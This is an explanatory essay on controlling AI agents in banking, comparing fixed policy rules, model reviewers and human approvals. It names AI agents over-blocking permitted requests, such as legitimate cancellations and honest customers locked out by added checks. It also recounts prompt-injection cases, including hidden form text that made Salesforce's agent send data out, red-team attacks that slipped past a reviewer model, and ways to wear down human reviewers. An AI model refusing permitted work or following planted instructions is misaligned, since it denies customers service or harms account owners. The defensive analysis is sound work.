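Past conversations are useful for testing a policy only if they include requests it should allow as well as requests it should block. Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate the airline policy five times and revised each version until it agreed with a second instance of the same model on recorded decisions. On new tasks, agents working under the five versions succeeded in 67% to 100% of runs. Nearly all the failures were wrongly blocked cancellations. The recorded decisions had included no cancellation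 that the policy allowed, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched them perfectly. A bank that tests its reset rule only on attacks could similarly end up blocking legitimate resets.

Mellafe Zuvic's ban on policy written by models would avoid these errors, but AWS's refund example shows that handwritten rules need testing too. A model's draft is probably acceptable if a person reviews it, tests it on honest and dishonest requests, and locks the approved version.

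### Permitted steps that add up to a theft

AWS's sample rule checks each refund separately, so on its own it would allow 20 refunds of $499, or $9,980 in total. A rule needs a running total to prevent this. PCAS can add up past events. In a test with a coding agent, it blocked further edits once more than 1,000 lines had gone without a security scan. A bank could total refunds in the same way. But Datalog has no built-in concept of time, so developers have to manage the timestamps for daily limits and waiting periods themselves.

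The email rule has a similar weakness. Suppose a thief gets into a logged-in session and adds a backup address, which the account system verifies by sending a code to it. The next day, the thief asks the assistant to make that address the main one. The rule allows the change because the address was verified before the request. A reset link then goes to the thief, and the owner loses the account even though each step followed its own rule.

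The remedy is to require the second factor and the three-day wait for adding a backup address too, or to accept only backup addresses that have been on the account for, say, 30 days. The account system must store the date each address was added, because PCAS builds its record of events within a session and could miss the connection if the thief adds the address in one conversation and uses it in another.

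Even a good rule on recipients allows some harmful payments. In the banking test, NOMOS blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs the agent redirected the payment to someone the customer had paid before. The policy allowed that recipient, although the customer had not asked for the payment. The bank would still need the customer's approval outside the chat.

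## Which decisions should stay in fixed rules

A policy engine enforces the rules a bank gives it, but the bank must decide which actions need a rule and which it can leave to judgment. Designers of agent systems disagree about whose judgment to use. Some would never let a language model grant authority, some would have a second model review each action, and others would ask a person.

### The case against a second model

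*Beyond Prompt Injection*, an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, argues that designers should expect someone to fool the model and should check the actions it proposes. Attackers can always find new ways to disguise an instruction, but code can reliably check whether a payment exceeds a limit. In the article's example, an AI purchasing agent tries to approve a $1.2 million invoice, and code rejects it because the limit is $50,000. The code also checks the vendor against an approved list and sends anything above $10,000 to a person.

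According to the article, this check must be ordinary code, because a second language model asked whether an action looks dangerous would have the same weakness as the first. A model may read an amount from an email, but code must compare that amount with the limit and the real balance. The article does allow a model to answer questions of pure judgment, such as whether an email is phishing, if the resulting action is reversible and a person reviews the larger cases.

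The article's main example also shows what a fixed check can miss. In September 2025, researchers at the security firm Noma revealed that text hidden in a web form could make Salesforce's agent send customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses, but its registration had expired, and the researchers bought it for about five dollars. The check allowed the transfer because the list was out of date. A reviewer that considered the purpose of the task might have flagged the transfer, since processing a sales lead gave no clear reason to send data anywhere.

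### Rules that depend on meaning

Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a language model that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. The model compares the call with the user's request and with rules that administrators write in plain English. If someone asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the model rejects the call. Google calls this system a policy engine, though it does not evaluate deterministic policy.

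Checking a proposed call against the user's request would be hard to write as code, because people can ask for the same thing in countless ways. That check would not stop an impostor, though, and neither would the task check in Oracle's prototype. The case for using a model is weaker for Google's sample rules. Two of them cap refunds, at $75 and $80, and code can enforce a cap exactly. Another allows shipping only to addresses that have already been validated. The reviewer would have to infer from the conversation whether anyone had validated the address, because the inputs Google lists (the user's prompt, the conversation, the rules, the available tools and the proposed call) include no lookup in the company's records.

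Google partly addresses the objection that a second model repeats the first one's weakness. According to SecurityWeek, Chrome's browsing agent has a separate reviewing model that can veto actions and receives only metadata about them, not the web pages the agent has read. Instructions on a hostile page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, though the page may still influence details of the proposed action. Google describes the reviewer as one layer in a defense that also includes deterministic limits.

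Google's and O'Reilly's positions are closer than they look. Google says the reviewer in its cloud service complements access controls and never overrides them, so it can refuse an action but cannot grant one that those controls forbid. O'Reilly's objection applies when a limit exists only in the reviewer's rules. For example, if a refund tool accepts any amount and the $75 cap appears only in those rules, the reviewer is the decision point for a $5,000 refund.

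### What happens when people approve

Asking a person avoids relying on a model, but people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness.

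Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but only 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

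The published counts also suggest that a person adds little when checking what such a reviewer allows. The reviewer let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused six of those, or about 5%. The testers might have done better if they had seen only a few difficult cases. Anthropic sells the reviewer, and the testers had no project of their own to protect, so the gap between the reviewer and the testers may be smaller in real work. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which a thief's reset request may not be.

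The reviewer does less well against deliberate attacks. When the safety firm Apollo Research attacked it, the reviewer missed 7% of the attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A bank could reasonably use such a model as an extra check, but not as an account's only protection.

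Approval prompts often leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files, and user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A bank would make the same mistake if it asked an employee to approve "update contact record" without showing the old and new addresses. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. It warns against systems that learn permissions from past approvals, since repeated approval may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust.

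Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

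The group with rules blocked the least, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The three conditions differed in several ways, so Yan does not attribute the result to any one feature. But a bank that writes "refer to an employee" beside every difficult case has made the same choice as these participants.

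Employees who review a model's recommendation may also defer to it. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people operating a simulated aircraft followed a computer's wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this tendency by showing reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wearing them down with requests, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

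*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several remedies, including rotating reviewers between tasks, tracking how their acceptance rates change as they tire, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. In a contact center, the last remedy would stop an agent whose bonus depends on short calls from approving requests. A bank could also copy Anthropic's experiment by slipping known frauds into the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch.

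Most of this evidence concerns people who approve their own software's actions. A customer who approves a payment with a fingerprint also proves they are present, which is useful even if they no longer read the details. An employee's click proves nothing about the customer, so its usefulness depends entirely on what the employee checked.

### Official advice and practice at Lloyds

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on August 20, 2026, which formal guidance will later replace, according to *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026). *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* (Turner) reports that the NCSC tells organizations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, set "red lines" it must not cross, and combine prompts with technical controls. Where a failure would do more harm than the organization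 can accept, the extra safeguards could include classifiers, which estimate whether something is harmful, and "deterministic provers". The advice does not pick one of the three approaches.

The NCSC's advice distinguishes people who approve each action in advance from people who monitor an agent and can step in. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC wants human oversight, technically enforced controls, and the ability to halt an agent immediately. Monitoring is better suited to actions the bank can reverse, such as a card freeze, than to instant payments.

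*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the NCSC wrote in May with agencies from four other countries, is stricter. It says organizations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would seem to exclude account recovery. For organizations that go further, it recommends sorting actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before any high-impact action. It also recommends a central decision point that checks every request and, as one more layer, a second agent that validates new tasks against policy.

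The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action requires human approval. This is probably meant to stop a model from skipping referrals, though read strictly it would also prevent the model from referring extra cases to an employee. A fixed rule can require certain referrals and still let the model add others.

Lloyds Banking Group also combines deterministic controls with AI agents. Kirsty Montignani, its head of security data and AI, said the bank had started with "low-risk, high-value" uses such as investments, pensions and customer support (Poireault, 2026, *Practical Lessons From Lloyds' Agentic AI Security Playbook*). She said a "deterministic part" of the security tooling is meant to give customers consistent results when agents deal with current accounts and loans. Agents can call only signed tools and cannot create new ones. No use goes live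 until everyone accountable for it is satisfied that the bank has dealt with the risks.

Lloyds also uses models as reviewers. Computer Weekly's *Using AI agents as judges in GenAI workflows* quotes Lloyds' data chief, Ranil Boteju, on "agent as a judge", in which several models score another model's output against financial regulations and the bank's own rules. Boteju also expects to keep people involved. The examples concern the quality of advice, which is hard to judge with a fixed rule, and not permission to move money.

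The harder case is the customer assistant that about 7,000 Lloyds employees tested before its planned launch in 2026. Bloomberg's *Lloyds Tasks 7,000 Staffers With Testing Out AI Assistant* (2025) describes it as able to plan and execute a payment. Signed tools would stop the assistant from inventing a way to pay, but it could still use a signed payment tool to pay the wrong person. Montignani said the bank's testing had found evidence of "agent hijack", so Lloyds has reason to also check the details of each payment. None of these accounts describes what gives a payment final approval.

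### Five criteria

If verified facts are enough to decide a request, the decision belongs in a fixed rule, because a model's opinion could only add errors to the approval. For example, a second factor and a waiting period can be enough to approve an email change. If verified facts aren't enough, the bank has to consider whether the requester controls the remaining evidence, because a thief can prepare a story that a model would judge plausible.

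The other criteria concern the harm from a mistake. The bank should ask whether it can reverse the action in time, how large the loss could be, and whether an error would hurt someone outside the conversation. It should count the total loss from repeated errors, since a $30 fee wrongly waived 20,000 times costs $600,000. Harm to outsiders matters because they can't object. If the bank resets an account for a thief, the owner bears at least the disruption and isn't in the chat to contradict the thief's story, whereas a wrongly waived fee costs the bank its own money.

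A bank can therefore reasonably leave a decision to a model when the bank can reverse a mistake, the total loss is small, and the bank bears that loss. If the possible loss is large and verified facts don't settle the matter, neither a fixed rule nor a model can make up for the missing evidence. The bank has to refuse the request or get better evidence, which usually takes time and an employee.

The table applies these criteria to ten actions that someone might request or a model might propose in a bank's chat. The harm columns show what could result from wrongly allowing each action.

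| Action | Can the bank reverse it? | Possible loss | Do verified facts settle it? | Does the requester control the other evidence? | Who else could it harm? | What should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more proof | Yes | Minutes, or an abandoned purchase | Not always | Mostly | Nobody, usually | Rules set the minimum, and a model may add to it |
| Freeze a card | Yes | Missed purchases | Rarely | Yes | The owner, if a stranger asked | Model |
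| Hold a payment | Yes, but a deadline may pass | A late fee or a lost purchase | Not always | Partly | The recipient | Rules, or a model for a limited time |
| Waive a $30 fee | Yes | $30 each time | Partly | Yes | Nobody | Model, within fixed caps |
| Unfreeze a card | Not after a thief spends the money | The card's limit | Usually | Yes | The owner | Fixed rule |
| Add a payee | Yes, until the first payment | The payment limit | Usually | Yes | The owner | Fixed rule |
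| Raise a spending limit | Yes, until someone uses it | The increase | Usually | Yes | The owner | Fixed rule, with a delay |
| Change a recovery email | Often too late | The whole account | If the owner has a backup address or second factor | Yes | The owner | Fixed rule |
| Release a held payment | Rarely | The payment | Sometimes | Yes, or a scammer does | The owner | Fixed rule, or an employee with new evidence |
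| Restore access when no login factor remains | Often too late | The whole account | No | Yes | The owner | A new identity check outside the chat |

The requester controls most of the remaining evidence in nearly every row, so control of the evidence rarely separates one action from another. It does explain why the possible loss matters so much. A model will sometimes approve a request based on a false story, which the bank can tolerate when a fee is at stake but not when an account is.

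Freezing and unfreezing a card change the same setting, but they should be classified separately because their errors have different consequences. If a model wrongly freezes a card, the customer can reverse it with a second authentication factor, whereas wrongly unfreezing a card may lose the customer money.

Fee waivers are the clearest case for using a model. Reasons such as a bereavement or a confusing statement are hard to list in advance, and wrongful waivers may cost the bank less than paying employees to review every request. Code should still limit the number of waivers per customer and the bank's daily total, because customers will share a story that has worked once.

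The decision to release a held payment is the hardest to classify. Passing a second factor is not enough, because a customer being coached by a scammer will pass. A fixed rule can release the payment if the reason for the hold no longer applies, for example because the receiving bank has confirmed who owns the account. Otherwise, an employee needs information from outside the chat before releasing it.

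### A model that can add checks but not remove them

The table's first row reflects an asymmetric rule, under which a model may add checks but never remove them. Let *R* be the set of checks that fixed rules require for an action and *M* the set that the model requests. The requester has to pass every check in either set:

required checks = *R* ∪ *M*

If the model can add checks but not remove them, someone who fools it gets no further than they would under the rules alone. Suppose the rules require a one-time code for a £900 payment to a new payee. If the customer mentions moving money to a "safe account", the model can also require a call from an employee. A thief whose convincing story leads the model to request nothing still needs the code.

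A bank must require the phone call in addition to the code. If it ranks the call as the stricter check and drops the code, a thief who has changed the phone number on file would have an easier check to pass.

The guarantee depends on which rules *R* contains. At Instagram, the rule comparing email addresses was missing, so there was no minimum for a model to add to. If a bank adopts the asymmetric rule but leaves *R* empty for some action, the model decides whether to allow that action.

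The rule also puts some honest customers through a needless check, because the model can't waive it. A customer abroad may have to enter a code even after giving a good explanation of the trip. The bank can still write an exemption based on verified facts, such as a flight bought with the same card, or drop a check that its records show is useless. A model may suggest either change, but the bank should test the change on past requests and apply it to everyone.

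### Honest lockouts and deliberate ones

Added checks lock out some honest customers. Suppose a bank handles 200,000 honest requests a day, its model adds a check to 1% of them, and 5% of those customers can't pass because they have lost a phone or are traveling. The checks would lock out 100 people a day, or about 36,500 a year. In the warden experiment, a second model's warnings also made deciders refuse more honest requesters, which suggests that a suspicious model could lock out a much larger share of honest customers.

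Employees can relieve much of the burden of the model's added checks without undoing the protection of the fixed rules. If an employee may remove a check that the model added but not one that the rules require, a fraudster who persuades the employee gains at most what the rules alone would have allowed. Holds that the model adds can also expire after a day unless an employee confirms them. The bank still needs a limit on how often the model adds checks, or a change of model could lock out thousands of people overnight. An outage could do the same. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* sets its sample gateway not to "fail open", which should block calls when the reviewer is unavailable. Blocking calls is sensible for payments, but customers would need another way to freeze a card.

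Some people will trigger lockouts on purpose. A controlling partner could pose as the customer and report a card lost. A scammer could cause a real security alert and then phone the victim about it, which would make the call more convincing. An attacker could send one-cent payments with alarming descriptions to 10,000 customers at a cost of $100. If each payment led to a ten-minute call, bank staff would spend about 1,700 hours on the calls and have less time for real fraud.

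A bank can limit the effect of a stranger's text by letting the text add checks only to payments to that stranger. The bank can require a login or the card details before freezing a card, and let the owner reverse the freeze with a second factor. It should also count the alerts each sender causes.

Repeated refusals need similar care. Claude Code starts asking its user for approval after its reviewer blocks three actions in a row, which helps an honest user whose agent is stuck. A bank that passed a requester to an employee after three refusals would give attackers a reliable way to reach a person, who might be tired. The employee would have to require the same proof that the rules do.

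Deliberate lockouts are riskiest when they lead to account recovery. If failing the extra checks sends the user to a recovery process that accepts weaker proof than an ordinary login, an attacker can fail them on purpose and then go through recovery posing as the owner. A check that the model adds should therefore never give anyone a way into the account that they didn't already have.
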